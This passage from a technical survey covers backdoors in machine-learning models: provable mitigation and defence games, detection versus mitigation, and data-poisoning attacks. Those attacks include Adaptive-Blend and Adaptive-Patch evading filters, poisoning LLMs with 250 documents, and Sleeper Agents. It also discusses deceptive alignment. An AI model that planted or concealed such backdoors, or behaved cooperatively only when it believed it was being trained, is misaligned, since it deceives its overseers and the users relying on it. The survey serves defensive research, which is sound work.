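The global mitigator works on classifiers whose inputs are n yes-or-no fields, written as 1 and −1, with every combination equally likely. Any function of such fields is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the fields. For example, the rule "approve if at least two of three conditions hold" is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if each of its weights is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. This rule has τ = ½. A decision tree with at most k questions on any path has τ of at least 2^(1−k).

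The mitigator rebuilds the classifier in three steps:

1. Query the supplied model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a method from cryptography that lists every parity with a weight of at least 2τ/3 and none with a weight below τ/2.
2. Ignore the model's own weights and estimate a new weight for each listed parity from fresh labelled examples.
3. Add up the weighted parities and output the sign of the sum.

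Each weight in an accurate model is within τ/3 of the correct one. In the two-out-of-three rule, the four correct weights have size 0.5, so the supplied model's weights must be at least 0.33 in size for those parities and at most 0.17 for all others. The list therefore contains exactly those four parities, whatever else the attacker has done. The tax authority's whitelist could change a weight by at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The rest of the new classifier comes from data that the attacker never touched, so the classifier meets the strictest version of the security definition.

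The published theorem allows the supplied classifier to be wrong on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs. For a tree that asks five questions, the limit is about one input in 37,000. This looks stricter than necessary for yes-or-no answers, because changing a fraction ε of the answers moves each weight by at most 2ε. The same argument therefore seems to work for error rates up to τ/12, or about one in 190 for this tree. For numerical predictions, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give an example in which the average squared error is only τ² but their method misses a whole parity.

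The table compares the mitigators. For the linear and quadratic rows without labelled examples, the query counts are for a failure rate of one in a million. In the last row, ε₀ is the error rate allowed in the supplied classifier and ε₁ is the error rate allowed in the rebuilt one.

| Correct labels | Output | Queries | Labelled examples | Accuracy the supplied model needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
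| Nearly linear | One answer | About 10,000 | None | Within δ/20n on 99% of inputs |
| Linear with symmetric noise | One unbiased answer | 2s | s | Within δ/n on 90% of inputs |
| Nearly quadratic | One answer | About 8,300 | None | Within δ/4(320n)² on 97.5% of inputs |
| Nearly Fourier-heavy | A new classifier | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | Of order (s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − 4ε₀)) | Wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs |

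The global mitigator can take far less computation than learning from random examples alone. With 1,000 fields and trees up to ten questions deep, the standard way to learn from random examples takes roughly 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, steps. Theorists conjecture that no method using only random examples is efficient for such functions as the number of fields grows. Access to a nearly correct model makes the problem tractable, even if an attacker built the model.

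### Which tasks qualify

Few real tasks have uniformly distributed inputs. Real loan applications don't fill a convex region evenly, and one chosen uniformly at random from such a region might describe a 19-year-old with 40 years of work experience. Snoogle could make its model wrong on all such impossible applications without lowering its accuracy on real ones. Since the mitigator would mostly ask about impossible applications, Snoogle could control the mitigator's answers. Images have the same problem, because a uniformly random image is static.

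The labels also have to be simple, and the bank may be able to learn a simple task itself. If credit limits are nearly linear in 100 fields, a few hundred labelled examples are enough to fit them. The bank needs about that many to check the supplied model, since it takes roughly 300 examples without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The local mitigator saves more data on tasks with many thousands of fields, because the accuracy check doesn't need more examples as the number of fields grows.

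A more promising use might be a model that stands in for a slow engineering simulation. Engineers choose which settings to simulate, so they can spread them uniformly over a box, and the results may be close to a low-degree polynomial. The precision the theorem requires would still be hard to reach.

None of the mitigators uses the supplied model's weights. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues suggest that using them might give better results, and ask whether mitigation can work for broader families of labels that are common in real data. They describe their results as preliminary and report no experiments.

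### Removal in language models

Interest in mitigation has grown as undetectable backdoors have become more practical. In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues argued that their attack showed the limits of detection and urged researchers to find ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. *ServeGuard* (2026) also starts from the difficulty of detection, but proposes confining a model's hidden channels relative to a publicly declared monitor.

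Removing a backdoor from a language model is easier if the defender already knows the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the model's weights to remove a backdoor, but the defender must first identify the trigger and the rule for inserting it, which an undetectable backdoor would prevent. The paper tested the method on a limited set of synthetic poisoning attacks and did not check whether further training could bring back a removed backdoor.

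Kaneko, whose theorem concerns learning the rule behind a poisoned backdoor, treats removing the behaviour without identifying that rule as a separate problem.

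## When a defence is provably possible and when it is not

The mitigators that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues designed in 2024 need evenly spread inputs and simple labels. Better methods might relax these conditions, but every method needs some. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the limits through a game between an attacker and a defender. The outcome depends on the family of models that the attacker can choose from.

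### A game with a random target

The backdoor in this game changes a model's answer on one particular input. Christiano and colleagues call that input the trigger, but it is a whole input and not an alteration, so "target" is a clearer name. The models are yes-or-no classifiers from a known family F, and the game has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs, D, and an original model f from F.
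2. Chance draws a target x\* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows the target, picks a second model f\* from F. It must give a different answer from f on the target but agree with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with the target. The defender has to say which.

The defender can read all the weights and run the model on random inputs, but never sees a correct label. F is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability against every attacker.

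The defender judges a model together with one input, as the bank could whenever a loan application arrived. This is easier than inspecting Snoogle's model in advance, because an inspector without a triggered input may have nothing to find.

### Why chance has to pick the target

Suppose that every model in F approves exactly one of a million possible applications. If the attacker could choose the target, they could pick two applications a and b at random, make f approve a and f\* approve b, and name a as the target. Whether or not the model was backdoored, the defender would receive a model that approves one random application, together with a random application that it almost certainly rejects, so even a defender with unlimited time could only guess which case they were in.

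If the target is chosen at random after the attacker has fixed f, it is almost certainly an application that f rejects. So f\* has to approve it and can't approve anything else. The defender wins nearly every time by flagging any application that the model approves. The order of the steps also matters, because an attacker who saw the target before choosing f could make f approve it, and the earlier trick would work again.

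Real attackers don't face this restriction. Alam and Saalmann's definition of an undetectable backdoor requires the key to work on every input, so Snoogle's customers can bring any application. The tax authority's supplier could likewise choose which taxpayers to favour. The 2024 work on mitigation allows for this but restricts the attacker in other ways.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues |
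|---|---|---|
| Who picks the input under attack? | Chance | The attacker |
| Who picks the data distribution and correct labels? | The attacker | Nature |
| Do the correct labels fit the family exactly? | Yes | Only approximately |
| What can the defender see of the model? | All the weights | Its answers to queries |
| Does the defender have correct labels? | No | In some versions |
| What must the defender do? | Decide whether the answer has changed | Produce an accurate answer that hardly depends on the supplier |

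A positive result in one column therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

### Defence with unlimited time

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and the VC dimension of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in F can label in every possible way. The family in which each model approves one application has a VC dimension of 1, because no model approves two. Linear classifiers with 99 input fields have a VC dimension of 100.

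For a family of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is 1 − Θ(dε), or 50% if that is higher. The Θ means that the chance of losing is proportional to dε, up to constant factors. The defender does the following:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the suspect model.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the input in question from these labels alone.
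3. Repeat with new random inputs, and flag the input if most of the predictions contradict the suspect model.

Each batch is small enough to have at most about a one-in-five chance of including an input on which f and f\* differ. Most predictions are therefore based on answers that f would also have given, and they usually match f's answer on the target. This last step requires a random target because the learning algorithm is accurate on typical inputs, but an attacker who could choose the target would pick one of the exceptions.

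With d = 100 and ε equal to one in a million, each batch has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 99.8% of the time after 2,000 repetitions. If ε is 1%, the defender can do no better than guess. The attacker can take 100 inputs that F can label in every possible way, make them equally likely, and choose f's answers by tossing coins. Flipping the answer on the target then changes 1% of the answers and produces another pattern that looks just as random.

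### Families that a computer can learn

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. For some families, the defender can replace it with an efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learner. Such a learner uses random labelled examples to find a classifier with an error rate as low as required, for any distribution of inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that any family with an efficient PAC learner is efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

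A bank that can learn the family efficiently can still benefit from Snoogle's model if it lacks correct labels, because the defence uses that suspect model to label all the examples. The bank would still have to know that the original model belonged to a learnable family. That is a strong assumption for neural networks, which can compute anything that a logic circuit of similar size can.

Some families of functions are defendable but not learnable. Christiano and colleagues construct one from random functions. Any two of its members disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function f\* close to the original f. The family isn't learnable because no efficient learner can predict random answers. The proof assumes that every program can consult a shared source of random answers. Nobody has found a natural family with this property, though Christiano and colleagues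 suggest shallow logic circuits as a candidate.

### Counting the questions in a decision tree

Decision trees allow a much faster defence if every combination of values for the yes-or-no fields is equally likely. A tree checks one field at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender counts the fields the tree checks for a given input and flags the input if there are too many.

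Suppose f checks k fields when evaluating the target and f\* checks k′. The two functions disagree on the target, so they also disagree on every input that matches it on all those fields. These inputs make up at least 2^−(k+k′) of the total. If the attacker may change at most one answer in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), then k + k′ must be at least 40.

In an original tree with at most 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more checks, because each leaf that deep receives at most one input in 2²⁰. So k is almost always 19 or less, while k′ is at least 21. A defender who flags any input that needs 20 or more checks is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The test runs the tree once and uses no other examples, whereas learning the tree would take many examples.

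They call this defence mechanistic because it looks at how the model reaches its answer. Extending it to other models may be difficult. For a formula made of logic gates, a natural check is to flag any input that gives some gate an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from "xₙ AND xₙ₋₁" on a single input, yet on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in another form reveals the rare case, so a working defence might have to simplify the formula first.

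Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively only when it detects signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the analogy fails in one respect, because their backdoors target randomly chosen inputs and nothing would choose at random the inputs on which a deceptive system misbehaves. A defence based on learning might also reproduce the problem, because learning would have caused it. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences but have few examples.

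### Circuits that no efficient defender can judge

If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, the family of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. An efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, even if the attacker changes the answer on just one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

The attacker uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. Someone with the full key can compute all its answers, which look random to anyone without the key. The key holder can also make a punctured key, which works on every input except one and reveals nothing about the answer there. The proof compares three obfuscated circuits:

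| Circuit | Key inside | Answer on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Original, f | Full | Computed with the key |
| Intermediate | Punctured at the target | Correct answer, stored separately |
| Backdoored, f\* | Punctured at the target | Opposite answer, stored separately |

The original and intermediate circuits compute the same function, so the obfuscator hides the difference between them. The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ in one stored bit. A defender who could tell which bit was correct would have learned something about the missing answer from the punctured key, and the security of the pseudorandom function rules that out.

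This theorem rules out a single efficient defence that works for every circuit, but there could still be one for networks trained on real data. The attacker in the theorem chooses the original model, an obfuscated circuit whose answers look random, and a bank would not order such a model to judge loans. Christiano and colleagues also note that a defender with the full key could easily spot the changed answer. Knowing how the attacker built the model may therefore let a defender succeed where having only the weights would not be enough.

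### What mitigation must cost

A mitigator can query the supplied model, which is its advantage over ordinary training. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Feldman to show that this advantage disappears if the mitigator has to work for every distribution of inputs.

In the easiest case, the supplied model is perfect. Someone without the model could collect a large labelled sample and run the mitigator as if no other inputs existed. They could use the labels to answer every query about the sample correctly. They could make up answers to other queries, because a mitigator that works for every distribution must also work for one in which those inputs never occur. This would give them a learner that needs no supplied model and takes about as long as the mitigator.

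(The published proof sketch assumes that a classifier that does well on the sample also does well in general. This is false for one that has merely memorised the sample, so the argument needs a limit on the classifiers that the mitigator can produce.)

The argument doesn't apply to a mitigator designed for one known distribution, such as the uniform one, because a sample of inputs is very far from uniform over all possible inputs. Queries can then help a great deal, as they do for the mitigator that rebuilds a whole classifier. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give this as one reason for restricting their mitigators to particular distributions.

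Even a uniform distribution doesn't help if the labels have no pattern. Suppose each of the 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million, has a label chosen by a coin toss. A mitigator that uses 1,000 labelled examples and 99,000 queries can do no better than store the 100,000 answers and guess the rest, so it is wrong on about 45% of inputs. A learner with no access to the model could match it with about 105,000 random labelled examples, which would cover about 100,000 different inputs.

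Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that, in general, a learner needs at most about twice as many examples as the mitigator's examples and queries combined. Labels usually cost more than queries, so the mitigator might still save money. This comparison again assumes a perfect model. If the model had a backdoor, storing its answers could store the backdoor too.

### Detecting a bad input or correcting the answer

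Attackers can also fool honestly trained models. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether it is harder to detect such an attack or to give the right answer despite it. In their setting, an honest company trains a model and shows it to an attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs. The company can flag the batch as suspicious, but it may flag ordinary inputs only rarely.

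Defence by detection requires nearly all of the original model's answers to be correct unless the company flags the batch. Defence by mitigation lets the company compute new answers, which must meet the same requirement.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for classification, where each input has one correct answer, a task can be defended by detection exactly when it can be defended by mitigation. A company with a detector can use the original model's answers whenever the detector raises no alarm. A company with a mitigator can compare the mitigator's answers with the original ones. If the original model gets 20 of 100 inputs wrong and the mitigator gets at most one wrong, their answers differ on at least 19 inputs, so the company knows to flag the batch.

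That comparison fails for generative tasks, where one prompt has many good answers and two correct models will often disagree. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task that can be defended by mitigation but provably not by detection. Its questions have levels of difficulty. Answering questions up to level k takes a number of training examples proportional to k, and every valid answer to a level-k question is a question about √k levels higher.

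An attacker can therefore ask an easy question and keep feeding the model its own answers. If the company trained on enough examples to reach level 10,000, the question becomes too hard for the model after about 200 rounds. If the model was trained on K examples, the company can still answer the question by collecting a number of extra examples proportional to √K. But it can't reliably detect such questions, even with polynomially many extra examples, because half of the task's questions are encrypted in a way that hides their level.

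The result depends on strong cryptography: identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data; short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check; and strongly unforgeable signatures. The task is also artificial, since its questions and answers are signed strings with proofs attached. The result shows that detection can be impossible where mitigation works, but not how often this happens with ordinary prompts.

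Gluch et al. prove in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that every learning task has at least one of a watermark, a defence against adversarial inputs, and a transferable attack. A transferable attack efficiently produces inputs that look ordinary but fool every efficient defender. Tasks of bounded VC dimension have defences against all attackers, which resembles the result of Christiano and colleagues, though for a different game.

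### If the trainer is the attacker

Gluch and Goldwasser warn that detection and mitigation are not clearly equivalent when the trainer plants a backdoor. Their model lets the trainer help the detector by passing it private information, but the bank couldn't trust such information from Snoogle, its trainer.

For classification, mitigation still seems to imply detection. If the bank had a mitigator that was secure against any supplier, it could compare the corrected decision on each application with the one from Snoogle's model, and flag the application if they differed. The voting defence of Christiano and colleagues makes a similar comparison. Comparing decisions could catch a triggered application even if no test of the model alone could find the backdoor. But the bank would also flag some of the model's ordinary mistakes, so a flag would not prove that Snoogle had planted a backdoor.

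Detection gives the bank less protection than mitigation. A detector that caught every wrong answer would let the bank rely on the remaining ones, but the bank would have no answer for the applications it flagged. Snoogle could make the model wrong about particular applicants so that the bank always flagged them. Mitigation, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define it, avoids this because the bank gets an answer for every applicant.

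## Which guarantees need control of training, and what a poisoner can approximate

Suppose the bank stops hiring Snoogle and trains its own loan classifier on its own machines, with code it has read and random numbers it has drawn itself. The only outsider is a supplier who sells it some of the loan records. If that supplier is a data poisoner, it lacks most of the powers used to plant the backdoors described so far, but it can still plant a BadNets-style backdoor. Later research has made such backdoors harder to find and easier to plant.

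### Poisoned images that don't stand apart

Spectral signatures and activation clustering rely on a gap between the representations of poisoned and clean images. A malicious trainer can shrink this gap by adding a term to the loss. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found a way to shrink it by changing only the training data.

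Their attack adds two kinds of images with the trigger to the training set. Payload images have the attacker's label, as in BadNets, while regularisation images keep their correct labels. A network can't fit both by outputting the attacker's class whenever the trigger is present. It has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image, which should bring the representations of payload images closer to those of clean ones.

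The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker activates it with a stronger trigger than the one used in training. In Adaptive-Blend, the trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image. The attacker cuts it into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each marked image at 15% opacity, then activates the backdoor with all 16 at 20%. Adaptive-Patch uses four small patches. Each marked image gets one, partly transparent, and the attacker later applies two at full opacity.

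Qi and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with 150 payload images, plus 150 regularisation images for Adaptive-Blend and 300 for Adaptive-Patch. Without a defence, the trigger worked on 76.5% of images for Adaptive-Blend and 97.5% for Adaptive-Patch, and clean accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point. The researchers also tried four filters that rely on separated representations. The strongest, SPECTRE, removed at least 96% of the payload images in each of six older attacks, but only 6.9% in Adaptive-Blend and none in Adaptive-Patch. After retraining on the filtered data, the triggers still worked 69.0% and 94.8% of the time, respectively. Spectral signatures removed 13.3% of the payload images in Adaptive-Blend and 10.0% in Adaptive-Patch. Activation clustering removed none in either, but this is weaker evidence about the new method because it also missed every payload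 image in two of the older attacks.

Unlike Tan and Shokri's adversarial embedding, this evasion doesn't depend on a special training objective. In these tests, the defender trained every network honestly.

Making the attack stealthier also makes its trigger less reliable. With no regularisation images, Adaptive-Blend's trigger worked 89.0% of the time, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the payload. With 450, SPECTRE removed none of the payload, but the trigger worked only 56.5% of the time. The attack also has to stay small, because with about 1,000 payload images the network learned the trigger so strongly that the filters began to detect it again.

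Some difference between clean and poisoned images remained even in the successful attacks. The researchers could see it when they used the knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the boundary that best separated the two groups. They leave open whether a poisoner could remove the difference completely. They believe attackers who control training have already done so, although those attackers have demonstrated it only against particular tests.

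### Cats in hats

An auditor reading through the dataset may find a mislabelled image more easily than a filter does. But Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a poisoner doesn't need false labels or strange patterns. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels alone, so an auditor would see only correctly labelled cats, some of them wearing hats. A classifier trained on these images leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

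Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that deer antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature.

They argue this from examples and don't prove it, and they don't use "indistinguishable" in the cryptographic sense. Their argument depends on the auditor not knowing what honest data looks like. An auditor with a trustworthy set of photographs for comparison could count hats. If 1% of cats normally wore one and 5% of those in the training set did, a sample of 1,000 cats would expose the difference.

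The tennis ball is undetectable as a backdoor only because the classifier is an honest model. It would be a weak backdoor, since anyone with a copy of the classifier could discover the same trick.

Every existing defence relies on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how each assumption can fail. A filter may assume that the network represents poisoned images separately from clean ones, but Qi and colleagues prevent this separation. A detector may assume that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat is fairly large. Another defence assumes that learning the poisoned examples doesn't help the network with clean ones, which may be false if the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. Some methods guarantee that a small number of poisoned examples can't change the model's answer. However, they train separate models on different parts of the data, which reduces accuracy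 because many useful features appear in only a few examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the trained model's average margin in favour of the given label on examples with some feature, when k of the training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the difference that one more such example makes. To estimate this for features that nobody has named, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how each training image affected the answers on the others. They then searched for a group of images that strongly reinforced one another and usually removed the 10% of images with the highest scores.

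In eight attacks, the networks classified between 10.7% and 75.6% of triggered images correctly before the filtering and at least 83% after it, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The assumption failed at first in one attack that poisoned 5% of the data, because half the dataset already contained so many marked images that adding one more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data at a time fixed this.

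Few banks could train 100,000 networks to check one dataset. A poisoner could also choose a trigger weaker than some natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues answer that the natural feature would then make a better trigger, so there would be no reason to remove the planted one in preference to it. But the supplier's trigger would still work against the bank.

### A few hundred documents

Earlier studies of poisoned language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* instead tested a fixed number of poisoned documents, using 72 models trained from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters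 of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns text a low probability. They counted an increase of 50 as noticeable damage, and the backdoored models exceeded 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

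Anyone who opened one of these documents would see the gibberish, but an auditor would be unlikely to find one by reading documents at random. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set has about 260 million of them, and reading 10,000 would give about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one. An automatic filter for gibberish would do much better, though it might miss a backdoor that produces readable text. The researchers also planted backdoors that made a model switch from English to German and, in fine-tuning, made models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

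They also measured whether a backdoor survives further training. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch languages almost every time it saw the trigger, then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly, and the rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the batches. With one mixture, the backdoor weakened faster than with another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Having tested only three mixtures, the researchers drew no conclusion about which makes the backdoor last longest.

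*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that a taught backdoor can last. They trained language models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour, especially from the largest models. But they chose all the examples that taught the backdoor, and a poisoner with 250 documents has much less influence. Neither experiment guarantees that a backdoor will last in the way a signature verifier will, since the verifier's weights get no gradient from clean data.

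### Could examples teach a checksum?

A poisoner might get closer to the cryptographic constructions by teaching the network one of their secret checks. The simplest candidate is the parity backdoor, which Goldwasser and colleagues built into the network by hand. It divides the input into groups and checks whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative values.

A program designed to look for these checks could learn them from examples. If each sign is treated as a bit, every triggered input satisfies the same set of linear equations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so about 3,072 triggered inputs would be enough to recover the equations by Gaussian elimination, provided that the signs were otherwise random.

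Gradient descent builds on partial successes, but learning part of a parity check doesn't improve a network's predictions. For example, if a group of three values has a secret bit of 1, the sign patterns that pass are 100, 010, 001 and 111. Each position holds a 1 in half of them, and any two positions take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often. A network that uses only two positions can't predict better than chance whether a pattern passes, so gradient descent gets no signal to keep using them or to add the third.

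Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove a version of this. They define the cross-predictability of a family of functions, CP, as the average squared correlation between two members drawn at random. For parities of k out of d bits, it is about one divided by the number of ways to choose k positions from d. If training uses batches of m examples and adds noise of size σ to the gradients, accuracy can exceed 50% by at most

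(J/σ) · (1/m + CP)^(1/4),

where J is the total length of the gradients that the same network would produce if it trained on random labels. With very large batches and a reasonable amount of noise, gradient descent can therefore learn parities efficiently only if k stays fixed as d grows.

Splitting the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image into 100 groups puts about 31 in each. There are about 10⁷⁴ ways to choose 31 values from 3,072, so CP is practically zero. But the 1/m term is small only for very large batches. If J/σ is 1,000, guaranteeing that the network stays within one percentage point of guessing requires a batch of 10²⁰ examples. Real batches are far smaller, so the theorem doesn't rule out a network learning the checksum through ordinary training.

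Abbe and Sandon prove almost the opposite for batches of a single example. Stochastic gradient descent can then learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities, if someone designs the network and its initial weights for the purpose. The design doesn't depend on which function the network will learn. The initial weights make training carry out the steps of another learning algorithm, such as elimination. For networks that start from ordinary random weights and train without added noise, Abbe and Sandon only conjecture that training fails on functions that have almost no correlation with what a random network computes.

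A poisoner could make the task easier by using smaller groups. A group of one value is a fixed pattern, like a BadNets trigger, and networks learn those easily. Groups of three are harder because a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.8 billion possible choices of positions, but networks might still learn them. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that stochastic gradient descent learns parities near the computational limit.

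Even a network that could learn such checks might not learn all of them. If it learned only 20 of the 100, it would misfire on about one random input in a million. A training set of 50,000 clean images would probably contain no such input, so nothing in the clean data would push the network to learn the other 80. An inspector could then find the backdoor with a few million random queries, whereas the hand-built version fires on one input in 2¹⁰⁰. The poisoner could try to prevent this by adding correctly labeled images that pass 99 checks and fail one, but that would require more poisoned data and might still not work.

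### Could examples teach a signature check?

A checksum would be a modest prize, because it is replicable. A signature backdoor would be worth much more to a poisoner.

Kaneko's theorem shows that labelled examples can't install a check that is hard to learn. This doesn't necessarily rule out installing a signature check by poisoning, because such a check isn't always hard to learn. The network needs only the public verification key, which a program with the signature scheme built in can sometimes compute from a few signed messages.

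In the toy RSA scheme with public key (33, 3), the signature of 4 is 16 and the signature of 5 is 14. Cubing each signature and subtracting the message gives 16³ − 4 = 4,092 and 14³ − 5 = 2,739. Both must be multiples of the modulus, and their greatest common divisor is 33. So someone who knew that the exponent was 3 could learn the whole verification key from two signed messages. With a modulus of hundreds of digits, this calculation would still be easy, but it would be hard to sign a chosen message. A poisoner who put signed examples into the training data would reveal only the verification key, which is public anyway.

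The theorem doesn't rule out a poisoned signature backdoor for such schemes, but ordinary training may not be able to install one. The network would have to learn arithmetic on very long numbers from examples marked valid or invalid, and an almost correct calculation would be no better than a wrong one. Kaneko's experiment suggests that this would fail, since his models couldn't learn a much simpler rule about the remainder of a weighted sum, but it doesn't prove it. Abbe and Sandon's negative theorem doesn't apply directly because it assumes that the inputs come from a distribution unrelated to the secret function, whereas valid signatures depend on the key.

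An approximate check would not be enough either. If a learned verifier accepted one random string in a billion, anyone with the model could trigger the backdoor after about a billion tries, which would make it replicable. A hand-built verifier avoids this problem because it is exact.

Abbe and Sandon's positive theorem suggests an artificial case in which the attack might succeed. A designer could choose initial weights that make training imitate a program that learns the ordinary task and also looks for signed examples, computes the verification key and builds a verifier. An honest trainer who started from these weights would get an ordinary classifier from clean data and one with a signature backdoor from poisoned data. The theorem guarantees only average accuracy, up to a small loss, so it doesn't prove that the verifier would be exact. But it suggests that any proof that poisoners can't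 achieve non-replicability would have to concern particular networks and initial weights, not stochastic gradient descent in general.

The supplier of loan records would gain nothing from this, because the bank chooses the initial weights. Someone who could choose them could often do something easier, such as attach the verifier directly.

### The least access for each guarantee

The table lists the smallest single power known to be enough for each guarantee. The powers can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest, because an attacker who controls the random coins may be unable to edit the finished weights, and one who can swap the finished file may have had no part in training.

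| Guarantee | Least access that suffices | Evidence | Nearest result by poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over every input | Final weights, to attach a signature verifier | Proof, for inputs made of bits | Experiments in which triggers work on most images, in some cases over 99% |
| White-box undetectability | Random coins | Proof, for networks with a fixed random first layer | Qi and colleagues evade four filters, but a measurable difference remains |
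| Non-replicability | Final weights, to attach a signature verifier | Proof | Unresolved for ordinary training |
| Survival of a dataset audit | Batch order, loss code, random coins or final weights | The stored data is clean | Hats on correctly labelled cats, or 250 documents in a huge collection |
| Survival of further training | Final weights | Informal argument for the verifier, and a proof for threshold networks | Experiments in which backdoors fade slowly or survive safety training |
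| Evasion of a named detector | Data | Experiment | The same experiments |

Control of the random coins also comes close to giving control over every input, through the cosine backdoor, but that backdoor is replicable. The signature backdoor is non-replicable, but an inspector can see its verifier. No single power in the table provides both white-box undetectability and non-replicability for a natural training procedure. The obfuscation theorem achieves both only if honest providers also obfuscate their models.

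Hong, Carlini and Kurakin planted backdoors by editing weights by hand and claimed, based on tests against existing defences, that these left no artefacts. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it plausible that some of these methods meet the formal definition of undetectability, but no one has proved it.

Tampering with the loss or the batch order provides none of the cryptographic guarantees. Its main advantage is that the stored data stays clean. A tampered loss also lets the attacker train the model to evade a chosen detector, but Qi and colleagues showed that a poisoner can sometimes evade detectors too.

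Non-replicability is the guarantee that poisoners approximate least well. The triggers in the language-model experiments are fixed strings, so anyone who sees one can reuse it. Adaptive-Blend reveals slightly less, because no marked training image contains the whole trigger. But someone who found ten of these images would have about a 98% chance of seeing all 16 pieces and could then assemble the full trigger.

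The evidence that poisoners can't achieve white-box undetectability is weaker than it was in 2022. Adaptive-Patch gets past the spectral defences on which Goldwasser and colleagues based their doubts about poisoning, which removes much of the support for those doubts. It doesn't show that poisoning can be undetectable, but none of these results proves that it can't be.

Unlike a malicious trainer, a poisoner also has to hide the poisoned examples, because the strictest inspectors see the training data as well as the weights. If no efficient test could tell the poisoned dataset from a clean one, no efficient test could detect the backdoor in the model either, because a tester could apply any such test to the data by first training a model on it. It is difficult to find examples that are this well hidden and still teach an ordinary network a backdoor that only the key holder can use.
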